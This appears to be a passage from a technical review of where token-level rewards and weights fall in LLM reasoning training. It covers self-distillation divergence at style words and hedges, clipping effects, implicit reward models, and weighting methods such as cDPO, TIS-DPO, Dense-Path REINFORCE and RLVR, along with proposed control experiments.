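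Zhao and colleagues sorted the tokens of solutions to ten problems into style words, mathematical tokens and the rest, then averaged the KL divergence for each group. They varied whether the models used Qwen3's thinking mode, which produces long, self-correcting reasoning. The table shows the results for two of the four combinations.

| Model | Thinking mode | Style words | Mathematical tokens | Other tokens |
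|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Both on | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Both on | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Both on | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Student off, teacher on | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Student off, teacher on | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Student off, teacher on | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

In every combination, divergence is 5 to 13 times as high at style words as at mathematical tokens. Divergence at style words is highest when only the teacher uses thinking mode, but it is already large when both models use the same mode, so the mismatch is not the main cause. When only the student uses thinking mode, divergence at style words is no higher than when both do.

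The "style" category is mixed, though. It includes "hmm", "okay" and "basically", but also "check", "instead", "or", "method" and "alternatively", which can mark a change of plan. It also includes "small", even though "smaller" is classed as mathematics. The table has no separate categories for answer phrases, boxed answers or the end-of-text token, so it can't be used to compare them with hedges.

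A high average per token doesn't guarantee a large share of the total, either. Suppose 10% of the tokens in a Qwen3-8B solution are style words, 40% are mathematical and 50% are neither. With thinking mode on for both models, style words would account for 43% of the summed divergence and mathematical tokens for 16%. If only 3% were style words and 57% were neither, the style words' share would fall to 17%.

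The kind of extra information the teacher receives also matters. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) applies self-distillation to image problems and gives the teacher additional visual context. In its examples, the divergence is concentrated on spatial labels such as "left", object names and quantities such as 141.7, and is near zero on function words and connectives. The paper's explanation is that the extra context tells the model what the answer is, not how to express it. These are selected examples without averages for each class, but they show that comparing two sets of probabilities does not automatically produce large values on connectives. A worked solution conveys a style of writing as well as content, and it also removes the reader's doubt about the answer.

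### What clipping does to style words

Zhao and colleagues were concerned that style words would dominate training, so they capped the divergence. At each position, every possible next token contributes a term to the KL divergence:

p_teacher(token) · log( p_teacher(token) / p_student(token) )

In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, capping terms at a fixed threshold kept training stable and prevented a fall in accuracy on AIME 2024. The large terms on style words may therefore have been mostly noise.

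The conclusion doesn't follow, because capping a term reverses the push on the affected token, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Clipping Reverses Correction*. A capped term is constant, so the student can no longer lower it by moving towards the teacher. The uncapped terms still shrink when their tokens gain probability, and all the probabilities must sum to one, so the student can lower the loss by taking probability away from the capped token.

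For example, suppose the only possible next tokens are "Wait" and "So". The teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.1. The term for "Wait" is 0.6 · log 6, or 1.075, far above the threshold of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used. The push on each logit is minus the derivative of the loss:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push without the cap | Push with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
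| "Wait" | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.50 | −0.04 |
| "So" | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.50 | +0.04 |

Without the cap, training makes "Wait" more likely, in line with the teacher's probabilities. The cap reverses this effect and makes it much weaker, so training makes "Wait" slightly less likely. As long as the same tokens stay capped, the loss is lowest when "Wait" has zero probability. The cap also ignores word class, so it affects a number in the same way if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the student does.

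Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in four configurations, each with and without the cap. The capped runs produced between 25 and 450 times as many solutions that ended in endless repetition as the uncapped runs, where at most 2 of the 30 solutions in any update ended that way. Inside a repetition, the capped student was more likely than its teacher to continue, which fits the reversed push. They ran each configuration only once, and they caution that these comparisons support their explanation but do not establish it.

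The two sets of results are compatible. Zhao and colleagues stopped the student's training solutions at 1,024 tokens, which left less room for a loop than the 8,192- and 18,432-token limits in the later experiments. They also report that training for more than 100 steps can make performance collapse.

Clipping is a poor test of where useful reward falls because it penalises some of the teacher's guidance instead of ignoring it. A cleaner experiment would set the loss to zero at style-word positions in one run, and at an equal number of other positions with similar divergence in a separate run. If accuracy fell less in the first run, the style words would have carried less useful information than the other tokens.

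### Hedges that help a model solve problems

A teacher hedges less when its prompt includes the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this effect with ten hedges, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check". They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it solved only some of the time. It averaged 182.5 hedges per response without the solution and 8.8 with the full solution in its prompt.

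Most of that drop comes from shorter responses, which shrank from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, but hedges also fell from 1.4% to 0.5% of the text. A reward that compares an informed teacher with an uninformed student should therefore tend to give hedges negative values. Hedges should tend to receive positive values if the reward instead compares a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with its base model. The sign reflects how the two models differ, so it doesn't show whether a particular hedge is useful.

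To test whether the hedges matter, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct solutions. The model had written one set without help and the other with the solution in view.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Solutions written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
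| Solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The third row shows how much a model's performance can drop from imitating confident, correct solutions. The missing hedges may not be the cause, because those solutions were also about six times shorter and may skip steps that only someone who knew the answer could skip.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the hedges. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, Kim and colleagues gave each of ten hedge words an advantage of at most −0.5, even in solutions with the right answer. The responses became shorter and the model solved fewer problems than with ordinary GRPO. Performance fell less than with SDPO, a self-distillation method in which the teacher has seen a correct solution, possibly because the ten words miss many ways of expressing doubt. Penalising ten equally common words that express no doubt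 would show how much of the drop comes from penalising common words in general.

Not every hedge helps. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, GRPO reduced the number of hedges while accuracy on harder problems stayed largely stable. SDPO had worked well on a set of chemistry questions with only six problem types. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, the shorter responses began to hurt its training score relative to GRPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is largely redundant on familiar problems and becomes more important as problems grow more varied.

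Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, make a similar distinction within one solution, which a score based on the word alone could not make. The solution contains "Wait" at tokens 54, 103, 575 and 1,273. They judge the first two productive, since the model identifies a misreading and makes a small correction. They judge the last two wasteful, and the final one leads the model to re-examine a confirmed step, using about 700 tokens.

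Their own score is each token's log probability, expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below the response's average. It uses no reference model, so it is closer to the plain log probability used earlier as a control than to an implicit reward. The two productive uses score +0.47 and +0.22, and the wasteful ones −3.87 and −4.13. But a log probability can't exceed zero, and most tokens in a typical solution are close to it, so the model was probably very likely to write the productive uses anyway. As with critical tokens, a nearly certain token can't change the chance of success by much. If an earlier token had already made the correction likely, an implicit reward for correctness belongs to that token. The wasteful uses were surprising, so they could have raised or lowered the chance of success. One solution with four labels is not enough to show how well the score separates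 useful hedges from useless ones.

### Why a reward may not carry over to a paraphrase

Razin and colleagues give a reason to expect that the log-ratio reward for checking a result will depend on how the solution words the check. A model that has learned that checking is valuable should reward it in any wording. Their reason would also explain why their implicit reward models failed on nearly all the paraphrases in the experiment described earlier.

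To calculate how one training step on a preferred response changes the reward of another response, they pair every token of the other response with every token of the preferred one. Each pair contributes the similarity of the model's internal representations at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient:

coefficient = same − π(a in b's place) − π(b in a's place) + overlap

Here a is the token in the other response and b is the token in the preferred one. "Same" is 1 if a and b are identical and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability at one position times its probability at the other. Tokens in the rejected response contribute in the same way, with the opposite sign.

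Suppose the model gives "So" and "Therefore" a probability of 0.5 each at both positions, and the preferred response uses "Therefore". If another response also uses "Therefore", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5, or +0.5. If it uses "So", the coefficient is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5, or −0.5, which is negative because the two words are perfect substitutes. If the representations at the two positions are similar, the training step raises the reward of the response with "Therefore" and lowers the reward of the one with "So" by the same amount.

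An explicit reward model has no such coefficient, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gains along with the original.

Razin and colleagues also prove a result for the extreme case of single-token responses, assuming fixed internal representations. The loss compares the preferred and rejected tokens at the same position, so the probabilities of all other tokens cancel out. Training therefore changes only the output weights of those two tokens. Any two tokens absent from the training data end up with equal rewards, so the implicit reward model ranks them no better than chance. The result doesn't hold exactly for longer responses, because their texts diverge after the first difference.

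In larger experiments, they trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as both kinds of reward model. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better response first.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
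| Mathematics | New responses from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the most relevant to written solutions. Both kinds of model had learned to recognise better mathematics responses almost perfectly, but on a second set the implicit models barely beat chance. Razin and colleagues treat the second set as the same subject in different wording. The sets may also differ in other ways, but the explicit models handled those differences.

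Implicit reward models without a reference model still did worse than explicit ones, so subtracting the reference model does not appear to cause the problem. Explicit models also kept their advantage when they scored every intermediate token instead of only the end of the response. The weakness of implicit models evidently comes from computing the reward from token probabilities.

These experiments concern preference training and whole responses. SFT has no rejected responses, but raising the probability of the expert's word must still lower the probability of its substitutes. A model trained with SFT should therefore be at least as biased toward the expert's wording as a preference-trained one, though the table doesn't measure this.

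### Telling a marker from a decision

A large reward on "Wait" could mean that the model has learned to value a correction at that point, or that it has learned to write like its expert. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by replacing the token to see whether the success rate changes, and by rewording it to see whether the reward remains.

The theory links the two. If a model is optimal for correct answers, a token's reward inside a solution equals the soft value after it minus the soft value before it. For two alternatives a and b at the same position, the value before them is the same and cancels:

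β · (log ratio of a − log ratio of b) = soft value after a − soft value after b

The left side comes from the two models' probabilities. Researchers can estimate the right side by forcing each alternative into the solution, sampling many completions from the reference model, and converting the success rates into soft values. If the left side is large where the right side is close to zero, the implicit reward is for the choice of words.

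The choice of replacement matters. Suppose the token after a mistake is "Wait". Replacing it with "Hold on" changes only the wording, while replacing it with "So" also removes its function. In the invented example below, the base model recovers from the mistake 40% of the time after "Wait" or "Hold on" and 5% of the time after "So". The fourth column gives the rewards for a model that is optimal at β = 1. The last column gives the rewards for a model that has merely copied the expert's habit of writing "Wait", and now assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Wait", 0.02 to "Hold on" and 0.48 to "So".

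| Continuation | Success rate | Base probability | Reward under the optimal model | Reward under the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 40% | 0.1 | +0.336 | +1.609 |
| "Hold on" | 40% | 0.1 | +0.336 | −1.609 |
| "So" | 5% | 0.8 | −0.105 | −0.511 |

Both models give "Wait" a positive reward, and the imitator's is nearly five times as large. Researchers who only replaced "Wait" with "So" would see the success rate fall and might conclude that both rewards are justified. Testing the paraphrase "Hold on" as well identifies the imitator, because it gives "Hold on" a lower reward than "So".

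The two measurements can also disagree, which leaves four possible results:

| | Reward survives a paraphrase | Reward disappears in a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the function changes the success rate | The model rewards a useful decision | The decision matters, but the model rewards one way of wording it |
| Removing the function leaves the success rate unchanged | The model rewards a habit, such as checking every step, where it doesn't help | The token is a surface marker |

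Wording itself can affect the success rate, as the opening "Alright" seemed to do in the token-swapping experiment. If "Alright" and "Okay" led to different success rates, their rewards should differ too, so it would be correct for the reward to change in the paraphrase. Researchers therefore have to resample after the paraphrase as well as after the replacement that removes the function.

In this test, the log ratios of the tokens in "Hold on" must be added up, because the phrase is usually more than one token. Each wording should also be reasonably likely under the base model, because the log ratio of a very rare phrase can be large by accident. The test also needs many more completions than the experiments on critical tokens. With 64 completions for each alternative and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, which is too wide to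 call two words interchangeable. With 1,000 completions each, it is about 4 points.

Testing every token this way would be impractical, but a sample is enough to estimate how much of the reward mass falls on surface markers. Researchers could draw tokens from many solutions with probabilities proportional to their absolute rewards, so that a token with a reward of 2 is twenty times as likely to be drawn as one with a reward of 0.1. The share of surface markers in the sample would then be an estimate of their share of the reward mass. With 200 tokens, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points, assuming that the test classifies each token correctly.

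## Training with extra weight on high-reward tokens

Classifying tokens one by one takes many completions, so researchers often test token scores indirectly. They train one model with extra weight on the tokens selected by a score and another without the weights. If the weighted model is more accurate, they tend to conclude that the selected tokens are the important ones.

Extra weight on high-reward tokens could improve accuracy even if those tokens had no special role in the reasoning, because weighting has other effects that could each improve accuracy. A weight scales how strongly training changes a token's probability, so larger weights act partly like a higher learning rate. Weights that favour improbable tokens can change the model's entropy and the length of its solutions. In DPO, weights can also shift the balance between raising the probability of the better response and lowering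 that of the worse one.

### Weighting the wrong solutions in cDPO

cDPO builds on the contrastive score s, which is low for tokens that are likelier in wrong solutions than in right ones. Ordinary DPO sums the log ratios of all the tokens in the wrong solution. Lin and colleagues multiply each of those log ratios by 1 − s before adding them up, and leave the correct solution as it is. A suspected critical token keeps nearly its full weight, while a token with a high score loses most of it.

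Three models were trained on solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and tested on GSM8K and MATH500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the averages are over the three models. TokenDPO adds a limit on how far each next-token distribution can move, and RPO adds a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution.

| Method | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | GSM8K, DeepSeek-math-7B | GSM8K average | MATH500 average |
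|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.4 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| SFT | 61.2 | 82.1 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 30.9 |
| DPO after SFT | 59.7 | 87.8 | 66.5 | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| TokenDPO after SFT | 62.3 | 83.3 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 30.8 |
| DPO without SFT | 59.6 | 88.9 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| RPO | 67.5 | 89.7 | 68.9 | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 67.9 | 90.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 33.4 |

cDPO has the highest accuracy in every column. Compared with DPO without SFT, it gains 6.7 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH500. But RPO, which treats all tokens alike, achieves over 70% of both gains. The advantage over RPO is 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH500, and for DeepSeek-math-7B on MATH500 it amounts to a single problem (35.0% against 34.8%).

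RPO's success suggests that cDPO's weights might also help by keeping correct solutions from becoming less probable. Right and wrong solutions to a problem share much of their wording, so when DPO lowers the probability of a phrase in the wrong solution, it tends to lower the probability of the same phrase in the right one. In Lin and colleagues' training runs, DPO reduced the probability of both kinds of solution. RPO and cDPO both raised the probability of correct solutions, and cDPO also sharply lowered that of wrong ones.

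cDPO could protect the shared wording without locating any mistakes. The invented probabilities below show why. Where the two models disagree, the example assumes only two possible tokens, and where they agree, they also agree about every alternative. The last column uses a simpler weight, 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the model trained on correct solutions.

| Token in a wrong solution | Probability under positive model | Probability under negative model | cDPO weight | Weight 1 − p |
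|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine digit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mistake | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Correct but rare wording | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In both columns, the routine digit loses most of its weight while the rare wording keeps its weight. Contrasting the two models only raises the weight of the mistake, from 0.80 to 0.97. Training with the simpler weight would show how much of cDPO's advantage comes from that contrast.

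Lin and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for cDPO (4 × 10⁻⁵) than for the other preference methods (2 × 10⁻⁵), because cDPO's weights lie between 0 and 1. But the correct solutions keep a weight of 1, so the higher rate strengthens their effect too. Without a run of RPO at the higher rate, we can't tell whether the last point or two come from the weights or the learning rate.

### TIS-DPO and its random weights

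Token-level importance sampling DPO, or TIS-DPO, weights the tokens of both responses. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, take two contrasting models, π₊ and π₋, and give each token the weight

w = exp( μ · clamp( log(π₊ / π₋), −0.5, 1.5 ) )

The clamp limits values to between −0.5 and 1.5. In the better response, μ is 1, so the weight is the likelihood ratio, limited to between 0.61 and 4.48. In the worse response, μ is −1, so the weight is the inverse ratio, limited to between 0.22 and 1.65. These weights multiply the log ratios in the DPO loss, which still compare the model being trained with its usual reference.

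The derivation starts from an ideal dataset in which every position has the same expected reward. Real data differ from this ideal, so the researchers correct for the difference by dividing each token's advantage by a weight, w. In the solution for the optimal model, w multiplies the log ratio. The derivation does not require high-reward tokens to be steps in an argument.

Liu and colleagues built the contrasting models in three ways: with opposite prompts ("harmless" and "harmful" assistant), with SFT on the better and the worse responses separately, and with DPO on the original pairs and on reversed pairs. They tested the method mainly on safety. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about harmful requests, LLaMA2-7B gave safe answers this often, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard:

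| Weights | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.4% |
| Ordinary DPO, three passes over the data | 79.8% |
| Contrasting prompts | 75.9% |
| Contrasting SFT models | 89.6% |
| Contrasting DPO models | 96.7% |
| All weights equal | 74.9% |
| Random weights | 21% |

The three-pass run matches the computation that TIS-DPO needs for its two extra models, so computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain it either, since halving all of them gave 95.8% safe answers and doubling them gave 95.2%. These checks are an advantage over the cDPO experiments, where the learning rate remains a possible explanation.

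The balance between the two responses is harder to rule out. Token weights can reach 4.48 in the better response but only 1.65 in the worse one. Setting all weights to 1 removes both this asymmetry and the differences between tokens. A run that gave every token the average TIS-DPO weight for its kind of response, better or worse, would separate the two effects.

The random weights are an imperfect control because they don't have the same distribution as the real ones. Liu and colleagues describe them as random numbers between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits of the clamp. If they drew the weights uniformly, a quarter were negative, while TIS-DPO's own weights are always positive. A negative weight reverses the training signal, so the loss falls when a token in the better response becomes less likely. Since a log ratio has an upper bound but no lower bound, the model may be able to lower the loss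 easily by making such tokens less likely, which would damage good responses.

Random positive weights, by contrast, should on average push in the same direction as equal weights, with more noise, so the result should be somewhere near 74.9%. The drop to 21% is therefore better evidence about the random weights than about where the estimated weights fall. If the researchers instead drew the exponent from that range, all the weights were positive and the drop is harder to explain.

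### Which tokens get the high weights

Liu and colleagues printed coloured examples in which words about safety have high weights in better responses and words that promote danger have high weights in worse ones. They also asked GPT-4 to list the words that make a response harmless, then checked where these words rank by weight. The average rank was the 88th percentile with contrasting DPO models, the 78th with contrasting SFT models and the 69th with contrasting prompts. Random ranking would give about the 50th.

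This is better evidence of where the high weights fall than the safety scores are, but the standard is loose, since the prompt's example of harmless words includes "use", "any" and "addressed". Content words may also rank above function words in general, so a comparison with content words that GPT-4 left out would be more informative. The paper doesn't break the weights down by word class, and a safety answer has no equivalent of a calculation step.

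The weights also rise towards the end of long responses, both better and worse ones, which Liu and colleagues regard as a bias. They multiplied the weights by a factor that shrinks by 0.5% with each token, which leaves about 22% of the weight after 300 tokens. The share of safe answers rose from 96.7% to 97.9%, so part of the original pattern of weights was unnecessary for the result and possibly harmful.

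A further experiment trained Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback, which mixes general dialogue with some reasoning and mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, the model scored 7.3 after TIS-DPO with contrasting DPO models and 6.6 after ordinary DPO. These scores combine mathematics with the other tasks.

### The same total reward, paid earlier

Dense-Path REINFORCE, the method in which Li and colleagues train further on rewards from a demonstration-tuned model, holds the reward itself constant. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that changes each token's log probability in proportion to a return. Li and colleagues compute the log ratio r of every token, with the half-trained checkpoint as the reference, and set the return of token t to

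r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

where T is the last token. In the comparison method, the model receives the whole sum only at the end, so every token has the same return, r₁ + … + r_T. The table gives win rates against the original SFT model on three sets of general instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Base model | Reward paid | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | At the end | 57.9% | 60.3% | 60.8% |
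| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Token by token | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | At the end | 55.9% | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Token by token | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | At the end | 46.6% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Token by token | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | At the end | 65.6% | 58.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Token by token | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% |

Paying token by token wins in all twelve comparisons, and on MT-Bench for all four models as well. Li and colleagues attribute this to better credit assignment. The two methods have the same average update, though. Their returns for token t differ by r₁ + … + r_(t−1), the rewards for text that already exists when the model chooses the token. Call this sum c. Its average contribution to the update is

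c · Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) = c · ∇ Σ π(a) = c · ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's weights. Leaving out the past rewards reduces the noise in each update without changing its average direction. (Li and colleagues' implementation adds a KL penalty and clipping, so the equality is only approximate in practice.)

The results fit this account. The gains are between 0.6 and 5.8 points for three of the models. They are 11 to 14 points for Mistral-7B, because training with the reward at the end made it worse than the SFT model it started from. All four models shared the same training settings, which may have been too noisy for Mistral-7B with a single late reward.

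An ablation in the same paper compared rewards with the same goal. One version used the plain log probability under the SFT model, and another removed the change in soft value from it, which moves reward between tokens. Li and colleagues prove that the two have the same average update, yet their win rates on AlpacaEval differed by 8.4 to 12.9 points. Noise or implementation details must account for the difference, and either could also produce gains as large as most of those in the table.

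The discounting experiments are more directly relevant to where rewards fall. If each token's reward were exactly the credit that token deserves, the model could learn from that reward alone, and discounting later rewards would do little harm. Li and colleagues tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1 and found the highest win rates at 1, where later rewards count in full. At 0.93, a reward 50 tokens away counts for less than 3% of its value. Later rewards therefore seem to contain information about earlier choices that is missing from the rewards at those choices.

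These benchmarks mainly test how well a model follows general instructions, and Li and colleagues' main results don't include separate scores for mathematics. In the R-AIRL experiments on GSM8K, policies trained on dense rewards did worse than those trained on a single reward at the end.

### Extra weight on improbable tokens in RLVR

High log ratios after RLVR fall mostly on tokens that the model found improbable. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* therefore increases the training weight of such tokens. It takes DAPO's advantage, which is the same for every token in a solution, and multiplies it by

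1 + α · (1 − p)

where p is the token's probability when the model wrote it. The constant α is 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.1 for Qwen3-8B-Base, so the weights are mild. With α at 0.2, a token with probability 0.99 has a weight of 1.002, and one with probability 0.2 has a weight of 1.16.

The paper compares this rule with two alternatives from earlier work. One does the opposite and favours probable tokens, with weights between 0.9 and 1. The other gives all tokens in a solution the same weight and favours solutions with low perplexity, meaning those whose tokens the model gave high probability on average. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts. AMC is a set of problems from American school competitions.

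| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average of the three | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO without extra weights | 35.7 | 17.6 | 73.0 | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| More weight on improbable tokens | 39.1 | 18.5 | 73.6 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
| More weight on probable tokens | 36.4 | 13.0 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| More weight on unsurprising solutions | 35.6 | 16.5 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 48.7 |

Favouring improbable tokens gives the best average, but favouring probable ones also beats plain DAPO, so the two rules can't both have worked by favouring the important tokens. On Minerva all three rules help, and the one that treats all tokens in a solution the same achieves about two-thirds of the best rule's gain.

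The two opposite rules differ more in the variety of their solutions. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with more weight on improbable tokens solved an average of 62.3% of the competition problems at least once, compared with 57.9% for DAPO and 53.6% for the opposite rule. Huang, Meng and colleagues attribute the last figure to low entropy. However, they capped increases in probability at 24% for the opposite rule, because training was unstable at the usual 28%. The comparison therefore changes both the weighting and the cap.

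Solutions also grew steadily longer during training when improbable tokens had more weight. Huang, Meng and colleagues take longer solutions and higher accuracy together as a sign of better reasoning. But a model that writes more has more chances to check its work, whichever tokens had the extra weight. The accuracy gain seems fairly reliable, since four training runs all reached or exceeded the reported level, and Qwen3-8B-Base also improved, from an average of 44.3% to 46.8%.

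*Sparse but Critical* tries a related approach that weights the advantage according to the divergence between next-token distributions. Meng and colleagues present it as a diagnostic and report that it can improve on their baselines. Divergence can be high where a model has only changed its preferred wording, so an improvement would not show whether the useful positions involved decisions or only wording.

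### Token weights for demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning has no wrong solutions to offset the weight on shared wording, so the choice of contrasting models matters even more. For example, we can apply TIS-DPO's rule for better responses to the earlier case in which SFT raises the probability of the stock opening "Therefore" from 0.2 to 0.95 and that of the better plan from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Contrasting models | Weight on the better plan | Weight on "Therefore" |
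|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-tuned model and base model | 1.80 | 4.48 |
| Models trained on right and on wrong solutions | 4.48 | 1 |

With the first pair, extra weight would make the model learn the expert's phrasing faster than the expert's choice of method. Accuracy might still rise, for instance because the model would learn the answer format sooner.

In Ruan and colleagues' SFT experiments on critical tokens in correct solutions, training Qwen2.5-7B on the same number of tokens, chosen by uncertainty or by attention, gave about 40% of the gain from training on critical tokens. This is only a partial control because neither selection is random, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from leaving most tokens out.

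### Random, shuffled and masked weights

Three controls would test more directly whether it matters which tokens get the extra weight. The first draws random weights from the same distribution as the real ones. The second shuffles the real weights among the tokens of each solution, keeping the solution's total weight the same. The third removes the extra weight from surface markers and keeps it elsewhere.

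Liu and colleagues came closest to running one of these three tests when they used random weights, but those weights had the wrong distribution. Lin and colleagues ran none of the three for cDPO. In their main comparisons and ablations, Li and colleagues varied when the reward arrives and how they compute it, but they did not shuffle it. Huang, Meng and colleagues used random choice as a control when swapping tokens, and for training they compared their weights with the two other rules.

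Shuffling the weights also changes the strength of training. The push on a token is proportional to its weight times 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so extra weight on a near-certain token has almost no effect. Suppose a solution has 10 tokens with probability 0.5 and 90 with probability 0.99, and the method gives the uncertain tokens a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1. The total push is 10 × 4 × 0.5 + 90 × 1 × 0.01 = 20.9. After shuffling, every token has an average weight of 1.3, so the expected total is 1.3 × 5.9, or about 7.7. The shuffled run would train with just over a third of the original strength and might do worse for that reason alone.

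A fairer comparison would shuffle weights only among tokens of similar probability and tune the learning rate separately for each run. In DPO, it should also keep the overall strength of the update on the better and the worse response unchanged. If the original weights still gave higher accuracy than the shuffled ones, with similar entropy and solution length, the most likely reason would be where the weights fall within the solution.

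Shuffling the rewards has a different effect in Dense-Path REINFORCE. If a response of T tokens has a total reward of R, the return of token t after shuffling averages R · (T − t + 1)/T, so early tokens receive most of the total and late tokens very little, whatever the original rewards were. Comparing against this control would show whether the rewards' real positions matter or whether giving early tokens more credit is enough.

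Masking "Therefore", "Wait" and answer phrases removes their extra weight but also reduces the total weight, so a second run, for comparison, should remove equally large weights from other tokens of similar probability. A mask based on word class would also remove the extra weight from critical tokens that are function words or punctuation marks. Researchers could avoid this by masking only tokens for which resampling showed no change in the success rate, at least in a small training set.
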